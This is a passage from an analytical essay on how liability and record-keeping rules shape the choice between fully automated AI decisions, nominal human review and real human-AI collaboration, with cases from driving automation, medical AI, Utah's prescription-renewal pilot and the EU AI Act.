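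So far the argument leads to nominal review, in which the doctor is still there but doesn't dare to disagree with the AI. The third step, to full automation, follows from the pressure on hospitals to cut costs, since removing a specialist who never changes a diagnosis is an obvious way to save money. Froomkin and colleagues acknowledge that cost pressure could lead to much the same result even without malpractice law. They also expect AI to replace consulting specialists, such as radiologists, long before it replaces the doctor who treats the patient.

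Their remedy is to define the standard of care as a machine plus meaningful review by a doctor. A patient could still argue that a particular override was careless, but not that overriding the machine was itself malpractice. They prefer this to protecting every override that falls short of gross negligence, which they think would encourage too many overrides. They admit that keeping doctors will be expensive, but worry that without doctors, future systems would learn mostly from earlier systems' decisions, and errors could go unnoticed.

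Legislators have so far shown little interest in requiring automation. *Automation Rights* (Lobel 2024), which argues for requiring it in some cases, reports hundreds of proposals to restrict AI and virtually none to mandate it where it performs better. Lobel's example of an accepted mandate is the rule that aircraft flying with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation must use the autopilot. Pilots stay in the cockpit under that rule, so requiring automation does not have to mean removing the human.

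### When nobody was careless

The argument about malpractice assumes that courts can tell a careful user of AI from a careless one. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, doubts that they often can. Negligence law makes people pay only for harm they could have avoided by taking more care, and more care may not prevent harm when AI assists them.

Selbst contrasts two kinds of AI. A self-driving car does something people already do, and anyone watching can see its mistake when it hits something. A tool that predicts which patients will become seriously ill is useful because it finds patterns doctors can't see, so a doctor may be unable to tell at the time whether a particular prediction is wrong. If no reasonable doctor would have caught the error, the doctor wasn't negligent, and the patient may get no compensation.

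AI could therefore reduce the total number of injuries while leaving more of the remaining victims without compensation. This makes shared work cheaper for a deployer, because the person's involvement brings the case under negligence law and the AI's opacity makes negligence hard to prove. Selbst thinks the law will probably need to require AI that people can interpret, so that courts can say what counts as careful use.

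Full automation can also reduce what the deployer pays by shifting the claim from negligence by the user to product liability for the manufacturer. Selbst objects that this would let professionals escape their duties "by buying a fancier computer." This shift only helps a deployer that bought the system, since one that built its own is also the manufacturer.

Negligence law is not always easier to apply to autonomous systems than to human-AI collaboration. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) expects developers of AI agents to argue that they couldn't have foreseen a harm because the agent caused it in such an unusual way. Abungu wants courts to recognise a duty of care for broad categories of harm and consider the details of the case only later, when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether that carelessness was closely enough linked to the injury. Until courts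 settle the question, victims may struggle to win under either arrangement.

### Keeping someone to take the blame

Other scholars expect companies to keep people in AI systems because people absorb blame. When a complex system fails, blame falls on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over what happened. Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers.

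Tschider's *Humans Outside the Loop* (2024) describes how a developer can use contracts to shift liability to users. The developer writes a manual that tells the user to supervise the AI and correct its mistakes, then refers to the manual in the warranty and the limits on liability. If something goes wrong, the developer can argue that the user failed to supervise. Tesla's manual, for example, tells drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and always be ready to act. By early 2024, this approach had helped Tesla defeat most lawsuits over its driver assistance. Tschider says American courts generally enforce clauses that limit liability, although the person supervising the AI usually knows least about how it works.

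Public attitudes may help such companies. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a car controlled jointly by a person and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one had made a mistake, people blamed that one more. When both had, they blamed the machine less. If juries react the same way, a manufacturer gains from having a human driver who can also make a mistake. But the participants were judging short descriptions, not hearing evidence or awarding damages.

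In these examples, the developer gains, and the person who takes the blame is a customer or works for someone else. A bank is in a different position because the loan officer is its employee, so if a court finds the officer negligent, the bank normally still has to pay. Blaming the officer may protect the bank's reputation or help its managers, but it doesn't remove the bank's liability. In the worked example, where a signature relieves the bank of liability for 40% of the harm, there must be another reason for that relief. For instance, the victim may be unable to prove that anyone was careless, or the law may treat a signed decision as properly made.

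Litigation over an earlier generation of software suggests that courts don't always accept a human signature as proof of meaningful review. Colorado Lawyer's *AI-Assisted Decision-Making and Emerging Tort Liability* (2026) discusses Colossus, a program that insurers used in handling claims. Human adjusters nominally reviewed its results, but litigants and courts asked whether the adjusters still had meaningful discretion in practice. State regulators investigated Allstate's use of the program and reached a multistate settlement with the insurer. In both the litigation and the investigation, the software counted as part of the insurer's own conduct.

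According to Colorado Lawyer, courts will probably treat newer AI tools the same way. The more an organisation relies on a system, the easier it is to foresee that the system's errors will cause harm. If the system makes the decisions in practice, the organisation remains responsible for the results, even if a person formally has the last word. On this view, nominal review offers little more protection from liability than full automation, and may look worse if the organisation has told customers that a person decides.

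### New rules in Europe and California

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers of software, including AI systems, strictly liable for defects. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive mainly concerns providers. A deployer becomes liable as a manufacturer only in certain cases, such as when it sells the system under its own name or substantially modifies it.

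The directive makes defects easier to prove. If an injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or a causal link between the defect and the harm, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions. Providers therefore have more reason to keep records, since missing evidence can count against them.

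The rule on harm with several causes bears more directly on human review. If a defect and a third party's mistake together cause an injury, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation. For example, the provider of a defective diagnostic tool can't pay an injured patient less because an inattentive doctor contributed to the injury. When the victim is a patient or bystander, this removes much of the advantage of a moral crumple zone. The advantage remains when the victim was also the supervisor, because a court can reduce compensation for the victim's own fault, so a driver who ignored the manual may receive less.

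The directive changes little for many deployers. It covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, but not purely financial losses such as those from a refused loan, so the plumber would have no claim under it. De Chiara and colleagues note that a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have introduced a presumption of fault for those who operate AI in a broad range of cases. The European Commission withdrew that proposal in February 2025. Claims against deployers for carelessness therefore depend mostly on national law.

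California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that develop, modify or use AI. If someone sues them over harm that the AI allegedly caused, they can't defend themselves by arguing that it acted autonomously. A deployer therefore can't escape liability by removing everyone from the decision and blaming the machine. The law leaves other defences in place, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. A developer can still argue that a careless reviewer caused the harm. The California law therefore makes full automation less attractive as a way to avoid blame, while the European directive does more to stop providers from passing blame to a reviewer. (An unrelated California bill with the same number, which the governor vetoed in 2023, would have required human safety drivers in self-driving trucks.)

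### Which rule favours which arrangement

The table shows how different liability rules would change the bank's choice in the loan example. It uses the same invented figures, including evidence costs, and changes only who pays for errors.

| Rule | Full automation | Nominal review | Collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank pays for every error | **21,000** | 22,500 | 22,000 |
| The provider pays for every error | **1,000** | 3,500 | 10,000 |
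| The bank pays nothing if a reviewer signed | 21,000 | **3,500** | 10,000 |
| The bank pays nothing if it proves careful review | 21,000 | 22,500 | **10,000** |

The first row is the earlier result, in which the bank automates only because collaboration costs more to document. In the other three rows, evidence costs don't change which arrangement is cheapest.

When the provider pays for all the harm, the bank has no financial reason to prevent errors, so it chooses whatever is cheapest to run. The provider would raise its price to cover the harm, but if it can't see how each customer uses the system, it has to charge careful and careless banks the same. The higher price would therefore not make review worthwhile. Even if the bank could escape all liability by proving careful review, full automation would be cheaper for it once the provider paid for more than 55% of the harm.

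The last two rows differ only in what the court accepts as proof. Suppose a bank that reviews carefully always escapes liability, and one that only signs is liable only if the court discovers that the review was empty. Nominal review then costs 3,500 dollars plus 19,000 times the chance of discovery. This is cheaper than collaboration if that chance is below about 34%. A documentation duty that helped courts recognise empty reviews could therefore move the bank from nominal review to collaboration. The 4,000 dollars the bank spends on evidence would save it 12,000 in liability.

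Insurance can undo these incentives. If a policy covers every error for a fixed premium, the bank faces the same costs as when the provider pays, so it automates. An insurer could offer a discount for human review, but the effect would depend on what the insurer required. In the example, a discount of 4,000 dollars for a signature would make nominal review the cheapest option, although the signature prevents only one error. To make collaboration cheaper than automation, the insurer would have to offer more than 9,000 dollars for proof of careful review, which is more than the 8,000 dollars of harm the review prevents. If the proof cost the bank 1,000 dollars instead of 4,000, a discount of a little over 6,000 would be enough, and both the bank and the insurer would gain.

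## Cars and medicine: who answers when control is shared or handed over

In cars and medicine, companies already sell both products that share a task with a person and products that do it alone. If rules about records and responsibility push organisations toward full automation, some sign of it should appear in which products these companies launch and drop.

SAE International, an engineering association, sorts driving automation into six levels.

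| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Drives with help |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and corrects the system |
| 3 | Drives in limited conditions | May look away, but must take over on request |
| 4 | Drives in limited conditions and can stop safely by itself | Nothing while the system is driving |
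| 5 | Drives anywhere | Nothing |

Carmakers also use the names "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" for more capable Level 2 systems. These may let drivers take their hands off the wheel, but drivers must still watch the road.

Level 2 can be collaboration or nominal review, depending on how closely the driver watches. At Level 3 the system and the driver take turns driving, so after a crash the carmaker and the driver may disagree about which was in control, the system or the driver. Level 4 is full automation within limits.

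### Recording a handover

UN Regulation 157 sets the conditions for approving Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. According to the text reproduced by MarkLines, an automotive information service, the system must handle the whole driving task while it is active, including failures, but the driver can override it at any time. When it can't continue, it issues a "transition demand" for the driver to take over, and any film or game on the car's own screens stops. If the driver doesn't respond, at least ten seconds must pass before the car begins a manoeuvre to stop. A car covers 167 metres in ten seconds at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h.

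Suppose a car issues a transition demand at 8:15:00. The driver grabs the wheel six seconds later and hits a stationary van two seconds after that. The driver blames the system for leaving too little time, and the manufacturer blames the driver's steering. Without a record, a court might be unable to establish who was driving.

The regulation therefore requires a recorder, the Data Storage System for Automated Driving. It logs when the system starts and stops, each transition demand and the reason for it, and each time the driver overrides the system by steering, braking or accelerating. It also logs emergency manoeuvres, failures and collisions. In the UK, a manufacturer seeking approval must explain how to download the data and how long the car keeps it, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*.

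This documentation duty makes shared control easier to trace. It works because control passes from one party to the other, so the recorder needs to show only who had it at each moment. A steering entry is also better evidence than a click in an approval log, because turning the wheel changes what the car does. But the recorder doesn't show whether the driver understood the situation, and its times are accurate only to about a second, during which a car at 60 km/h travels 17 metres. Its data also couldn't be used to divide responsibility in a Level 2 car, where the driver and the system are both supposed to work all the time.

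The UN working party on automated vehicles agreed that the recorder's data could help to settle liability but that this was not the primary goal, according to minutes published by GlobalAutoRegs. The duty to record is also not limited to cars with a driver. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) describes work on a recorder specification for a broader UN regulation on automated driving. The recorder is meant to help authorities monitor safety and investigate incidents.

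### A person in the car who is not the driver

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates a legal role between driver and passenger to deal with the handover. A "user-in-charge" is someone who is in a position to control the vehicle but isn't controlling it while an authorised automated feature is engaged. They generally commit no offence through the way the car drives, but this immunity doesn't cover their own condition, so someone too drunk to take over can still commit an offence.

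The Act also covers the seconds after a handover. If the automated feature put the car in a dangerous position, the person who takes over is still immune from prosecution for the result, unless their own driving then falls below the standard of a careful and competent driver. In the van example, a court would have to judge only two seconds of human driving, and the recorder would show when they began. Gathering evidence about the person still takes some effort, but the law has reduced how much is needed.

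While the feature is engaged, an organisation called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how the car drives. According to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a summary by the law firm Shakespeare Martineau, a car designed to travel without a user-in-charge also needs a licensed operator. Removing the person therefore adds a second organisation that must answer to the regulator, which gives companies a reason to keep someone in the car. The government has planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

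### Two crashes with a human supervisor

In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was in automated mode, and Uber employed an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to sit behind the wheel and intervene if necessary. Federal investigators could reconstruct what the car and Vasquez had each done. The car's data showed that its sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but its software had kept changing how it classified her. A camera inside the car showed that Vasquez had been looking down.

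The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. It also blamed Uber's weak safety procedures and poor supervision of its operators. An Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

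Uber settled with Herzberg's family, but in the criminal case Vasquez served as a moral crumple zone. The case also counts against the assumption that a person's part in shared work is hard to trace, since one camera produced strong evidence about the operator. If anything, it suggests why a company might want to keep a supervisor and record what that person does.

A later case cost the manufacturer more. In 2019, George McGee was using Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside it. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

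Tesla's share of the roughly $129 million in compensatory damages was $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla therefore owes about 74% of the total damages, though it bore a third of the fault. McGee had already settled, and Tesla reportedly refused a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

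Some of the evidence for this verdict came from crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs it couldn't find. An expert they hired recovered the data from the car's computer. The machine's part in a shared task may be easy to log, but outsiders still depend on the company for access to the records.

Tesla has appealed. The case was listed as pending after the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, filed a brief in July 2026 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026). The Chamber argues that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt safety features that are not industry standard. Florida's attorney general wants the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Based on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages,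 that limit would be about $128 million.

If the verdict stands, a warning to keep watching the road will protect carmakers less than it did when Tesla was winning most such cases. They could respond by monitoring drivers more closely, which would improve shared control, or by building cars that don't need a driver's attention.

### Why carmakers dropped Level 3

Mercedes-Benz and BMW both put Level 3 systems on the market and have since pulled back. Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class in January 2026. BMW planned to end Personal Pilot L3 with the new version of the 7 Series in April, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). The article attributes both decisions to the technology being expensive and working in few situations.

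In the US, Drive Pilot worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph, according to TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. Drivers bought the hardware and then paid $2,500 a year. Someone who spent 100 hours a year in suitable traffic jams would have paid $25 an hour, plus the hardware, to look away from the road. These limits and the price help explain why demand was weak.

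There is much less evidence that liability was a reason. A report by the Internet Info Agency (2026) lists carmakers' legal liability during Level 3 driving among the pressures on Mercedes. But EVMagz, citing the German newspaper Handelsblatt, attributes the decision to high costs, technical complexity and limited demand. Liability and cost overlap somewhat, because a carmaker that expects to pay for crashes will count those payments as a cost. Still, WardsAuto reports that Mercedes is developing a new Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph and testing a Level 4 prototype in Abu Dhabi. Mercedes would be unlikely to build systems that make it responsible for more driving if liability were its main concern.

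For now, both companies are replacing Level 3 with systems that require the driver to watch the road. BMW's old system let drivers look away at up to 60 km/h. S&P Global Mobility (2026) reports that the newer one allows hands-off motorway driving at up to 130 km/h for a fraction of the cost, and expects Level 2+ to spread much faster than Level 3 through 2030. Customers get help on far more of the journey and are usually still legally the driver.

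That outcome fits the rival claim better than the auditability claim, since a person stays in the car with less to do and much of the responsibility. But the technical limits and prices are enough to explain it. The reported reasons for dropping Level 3 don't include the cost of the recorder or of storing its data.

Other companies have gone straight to Level 4. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has carried passengers without anyone in the driver's seat since 2020 and now operates in several American cities. Its cars never hand control to a passenger, so there is no argument about who was in control. But the company still has to disclose what its cars recorded. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors company, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had just struck, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits,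 and the company later admitted giving federal regulators a false report, even though the car had recorded the incident.

### Software that diagnoses and software that advises

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye, and patients may go blind if nobody finds the damage in time. LumineticsCore, originally called IDx-DR, looks for this damage without a doctor. A clinic assistant photographs the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year. In 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI system authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In a trial at ten primary care sites, it correctly identified about 87% of patients with the disease and about 90% of those without it.

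The manufacturer, Digital Diagnostics, carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for the system's diagnoses. No clinician's judgement enters the diagnosis, so liability doesn't have to be divided between the company and a clinician. If 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the software will miss about 26 of them, and the company can estimate what those misses will cost and include it in the price. The clinic is in much the same position as the bank in the loan example when the provider pays for every error, a case in which the bank automated.

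This is some of the best evidence for the claim in medicine, but it depends on a narrow task with a clear answer. It also depends on the manufacturer's willingness to accept liability, which no record-keeping rule required it to do.

American device law favours the opposite arrangement, because the 21st Century Cures Act lets developers sell some decision support software without FDA review. The wording of the Act quoted by Hooper Lundy, a health care law firm, and a summary by the CITI Program, which trains researchers, set out four conditions:

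- The software doesn't analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or similar patterns.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's history or published studies.
- It supports a health professional's decisions or makes recommendations to the professional.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

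The last two conditions rule out full automation because they require a professional to receive the advice. A company that removes the doctor may have to pay for trials and an FDA application it could otherwise have avoided. The fourth condition is also a kind of documentation duty, since the developer has to show doctors the basis for a recommendation. Here the paperwork makes an assisting tool cheaper to bring to market than a fully automated one.

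In January 2026 the FDA issued new guidance on these conditions, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), and replaced it with another version on 29 January. Previously, exempt software had to offer a list of options. The FDA will now tolerate software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes the change as part of a more hands-off approach that lets more products reach the market without review.

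Urgent decisions are still a problem for developers. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA has moved them to the fourth condition for exemption because it believes a doctor who must act immediately may have no chance to review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA hasn't defined which decisions count as time-critical. According to the National Law Review, it will also consider how automated the software is when judging whether a doctor can review it independently. More automation therefore weakens the case for exemption.

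The exemption doesn't cover software that reads scans, so a tool that only advises a radiologist needs FDA review, just as the autonomous eye test does. The exemption also depends on what the software is meant to let a doctor do, so an exempt product doesn't automatically become a medical device when a doctor accepts every recommendation unread. Accepting a single recommendation unread is also easier than choosing from a list. So the rule encourages developers to keep a doctor in the process but doesn't ensure that the doctor contributes anything.

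### How mock jurors judge a doctor who disagreed

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how people judge a radiologist who overrules an AI and turns out to be wrong. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, 1,334 US adults read about a patient suing a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied what participants were told about AI, then asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

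| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found it | 73% | 79% |
| The AI found it, and its findings are often wrong | 49% | 73% |

A radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had found was 17 percentage points more likely to be judged liable than one who used no AI. Agreeing with the AI lowered that likelihood by much less. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) quotes Bernstein as warning that a radiologist could be worse off legally than if there had been no AI.

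The result supports part of Froomkin and colleagues' argument that malpractice law could discourage doctors from overriding machines. Under the conditions tested, a radiologist who is unsure has a legal reason to report whatever the AI flags. This encourages review in name only, and it could also lead a hospital to avoid AI altogether. The experiment doesn't show that hospitals would remove radiologists. It also tested only missed diseases, so it doesn't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who accepted a false alarm that led to surgery on a healthy patient.

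The last row of the table shows that documentation can protect a doctor who disagrees with the AI. Participants who learned how often the AI's findings were wrong were much less likely to blame the radiologist for missing the bleed, although the difference for lung cancer was small. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* also reports that participants judged the radiologist less harshly when they were given error rates. Requiring AI providers to publish reliable error rates would therefore make it safer for doctors to use their own judgement.

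A record of the doctor's own work can help too. In a follow-up using the brain bleed case, the AI found the bleed and the radiologist missed it. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of participants blamed a radiologist who had read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% for one who had read it twice. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the follow-up as part of the same line of research.

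Whether a hospital would pay for the second reading depends partly on how much it would save in lawsuits. Suppose a lost case costs $1 million and one scan in 100,000 leads to a trial. Reducing the chance of losing by 22 percentage points saves $220,000 per trial on average, or $2.20 per scan. If a second reading takes two minutes and a radiologist costs $240 an hour, it adds $8 per scan. With these invented figures, protection from lawsuits wouldn't justify the second reading, although finding more bleeds might.

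In November 2026 the American Medical Association urged Congress and state lawmakers to shield doctors from lawsuits over harm that AI products do to patients (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*). How such a law would affect the choice between sharing control with AI and handing it over depends on the law's conditions. If it protected doctors only when they followed the AI, they would have another reason not to disagree with it.

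### Prescriptions without a prescriber in Utah

Utah is testing how far a company can automate a doctor's decision. In its best-known pilot, Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines, excluding controlled substances. State and federal law don't normally allow this. KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived its own requirements and that the FDA has indicated it doesn't plan to intervene. Fully automated products therefore face a lighter federal burden in practice than the rules on decision support suggest.

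The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, requires the company to log every decision point in the system so that others can review it. It also divides the pilot into three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
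2. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review each renewal afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Doctronic must report to the state how often its doctors agree with the AI. If the first 250 reviews found no serious errors, that would show with 95% confidence that the true rate of serious errors was below about 1.2%. After 1,250 reviews with none, that upper limit would fall to 0.24%.

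The agreement uses doctors' reviews to decide when the company can stop needing them. Suppose the system handles 10,000 renewals a month and each review takes two minutes. Reviewing all of them would take 333 hours, while reviewing 5–10% would take between 17 and 33. Records help bring about full automation here by making it possible to show that the system can work alone. This differs from the claim, which is that shared work becomes too expensive to document.

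The change has been slower than the small number of patients in the first phase might suggest. After about three months, a practitioner still had to authorise every renewal, and the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every order in July 2026, though Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon. In March, eleven members of the licensing board had asked the state to halt the programme because of the risk of side effects and drug interactions.

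A doctor's approval may not add much to an ordinary renewal. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says that clinicians often work through a queue of requests, many from colleagues' patients, with little individual review. Automating that work would replace a review that is already close to nominal. But the memorandum also says that recent test results and changes in a patient's condition matter most in chronic disease, the area the pilot covers. For some blood thinners it proposes a doctor's visit after about 90 days and a review twice a year, which would restore human review where the risk is higher.

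Under the agreement, the state will not discipline a clinician who relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient. In the later phases, a prescription could carry the name of someone who had not looked at it before the patient received the medicine. This goes further than nominal review, in which the person at least approves the decision. Patients can still sue the clinician or the company, because the agreement leaves all legal remedies in place.

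It is less clear who would pay for a serious mistake. Doctronic has said that a special malpractice policy covers its AI and holds it to the same legal standards as a doctor, according to Fortune (2026). The insurer doesn't appear to have been named publicly, and the agreement with Utah doesn't require insurance. The company's terms of service stated that it could not be liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing these protections for renewals, and the state's presentation lists changes to the terms among the improvements to the pilot. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, explains that courts have not yet decided whether a company like this has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs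 a prescription.

By October 2026, Utah also had pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for other states, would license advanced AI services as health care providers, require cover equivalent to malpractice insurance, and preserve patients' right to human review. If states adopted it, automated care would be easier to offer, but a provider would be clearly responsible for harm.

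Utah's draft legislation, published on 24 November 2026 for the 2027 session, is meant to stop companies from passing off a signature as a review. The draft divides clinical AI into three classes, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider makes a decision. A directive system acts first, under an approved written protocol, and a provider reviews the action later. An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review.

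Under the draft, meaningful review requires a licensed provider to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it. The draft also lists five things that don't count as meaningful review. A company that employed a doctor only to sign would legally be running an autonomous system, so it would gain nothing from the signature. To enforce this, the state would need evidence that the doctor had evaluated the output, which a log of approvals can't provide.

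## What AI and data protection laws require when a person takes part

Utah's draft law is one of many that address human involvement in automated decisions, and their requirements differ. Some give deployers the same duties whether or not a person takes part in the decision. Others relax those duties when a person does, and a few forbid organisations to leave the decision to a machine.

### Duties that apply with or without a person

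The EU's AI Act places its most demanding duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists credit scoring and CV-sorting software as examples. The provider must design the system for logging (Article 12) and human oversight (Article 14). Before selling it, the provider must also write technical documentation that includes an assessment of the human oversight the system needs (Article 11). Under Article 26, the deployer must assign competent overseers, follow the provider's instructions and generally keep the logs for at least six months.

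A bank can't avoid these duties by having a loan officer decide every case. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's classification depends on its intended purpose. Human involvement doesn't change that purpose, so it "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk."

The duties also apply if a bank removes the loan officer. Article 14 requires human oversight of every high-risk system, but it generally doesn't require a person to approve each output. A bank could let the system refuse applicants by itself while one employee monitors the results and can intervene. The bank still has to pay that employee, but one person can oversee thousands of decisions.

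These duties add little to the burden of documenting shared work, because most of the records they require describe the system. The Act doesn't require a bank to record why a loan officer agreed or disagreed with a score. It comes closer to requiring records of human judgment for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the logs must identify the people who verified a match.

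Article 86 of the EU AI Act could create more work for deployers when a person and an AI system share a decision. When a deployer uses the output of most kinds of high-risk system to make a decision that seriously affects someone, that person has a right to an explanation of the main elements of the decision and the system's role in it. Under full automation, the bank can explain the system's role in a sentence. If the officer had a back-and-forth exchange with the system about the plumber's income, the bank needs some record of that exchange.

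The plumber's loan is also a borderline case under the Act. The Commission counts sole traders as natural persons, but its draft excludes a system that scores an unincorporated business using only business data. The bank's model would probably fall under the Act if it used the plumber's personal income, but might not if it used only the business accounts.

Some American rules also apply whether or not a person takes part in the decision. California's employment discrimination regulations, in force since October 2025, cover computer systems that make a decision or help a person make one. Employers must keep the related data for four years in both cases.

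Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required deployers of high-risk systems to run risk management programmes and write impact assessments. Legislators postponed it to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027. The new law covers technology that materially influences important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing, so adding a person doesn't exempt a system. Deployers must tell people about the technology, explain unfavourable outcomes, and give people a way to correct wrong data and ask for human review.

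### Dates and unfinished guidance in Europe

Most of the EU duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring and recruitment. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

Legislators gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out by October 2026. A provider that follows these standards is legally presumed to comply, so without the rest, companies still can't know exactly how much evidence will be enough.

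The amending regulation also reduces some of the burden. Smaller providers may use a simplified form for their technical documentation. Companies must support their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee any particular level of it. People who oversee high-risk systems must still have the necessary competence.

Before a bank uses an AI system to score individuals' credit, it must also write an assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights and describe how people will oversee it. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is taking comments on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027. The bank writes the assessment before deployment and updates it when something relevant changes, so the work doesn't grow with each file that an officer reviews.

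The Commission's guidelines on classification also appeared to be unfinished in early December. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software company, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. National authorities will probably still follow the guidelines.

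### Exceptions for clerical work

Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a system from the high-risk class if the system does only certain limited tasks. The table gives examples based on the Commission's draft.

| Exempt task | Would qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents as more or less useful |
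| Improving work a person has finished | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting departures from past decisions | Comparing officials' completed eligibility checks with earlier ones | Proposing a new assessment based on past decisions |
| Preparing for an assessment | Finding the relevant legal provisions | Recommending an outcome in the case |

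A provider that relies on the exemption must still document why it applies and register the system in an EU database, according to Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog. In the blog's hiring examples, software that extracts information from CVs or schedules interviews can qualify. Software that drafts a job description can qualify if a recruiter has supplied the tasks and qualifications, but not if it chooses the qualifications itself.

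None of these exceptions apply to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically evaluating someone's personal characteristics, such as their health, reliability or economic situation. Estimating the plumber's risk of default is profiling, so the bank's model remains high-risk however carefully the officer reviews its estimates.

The Commission also tries to stop providers from designing systems to avoid the rules. It assesses connected components together if their joint output materially influences a decision, and does the same for AI agents that work together. A provider can't exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement."

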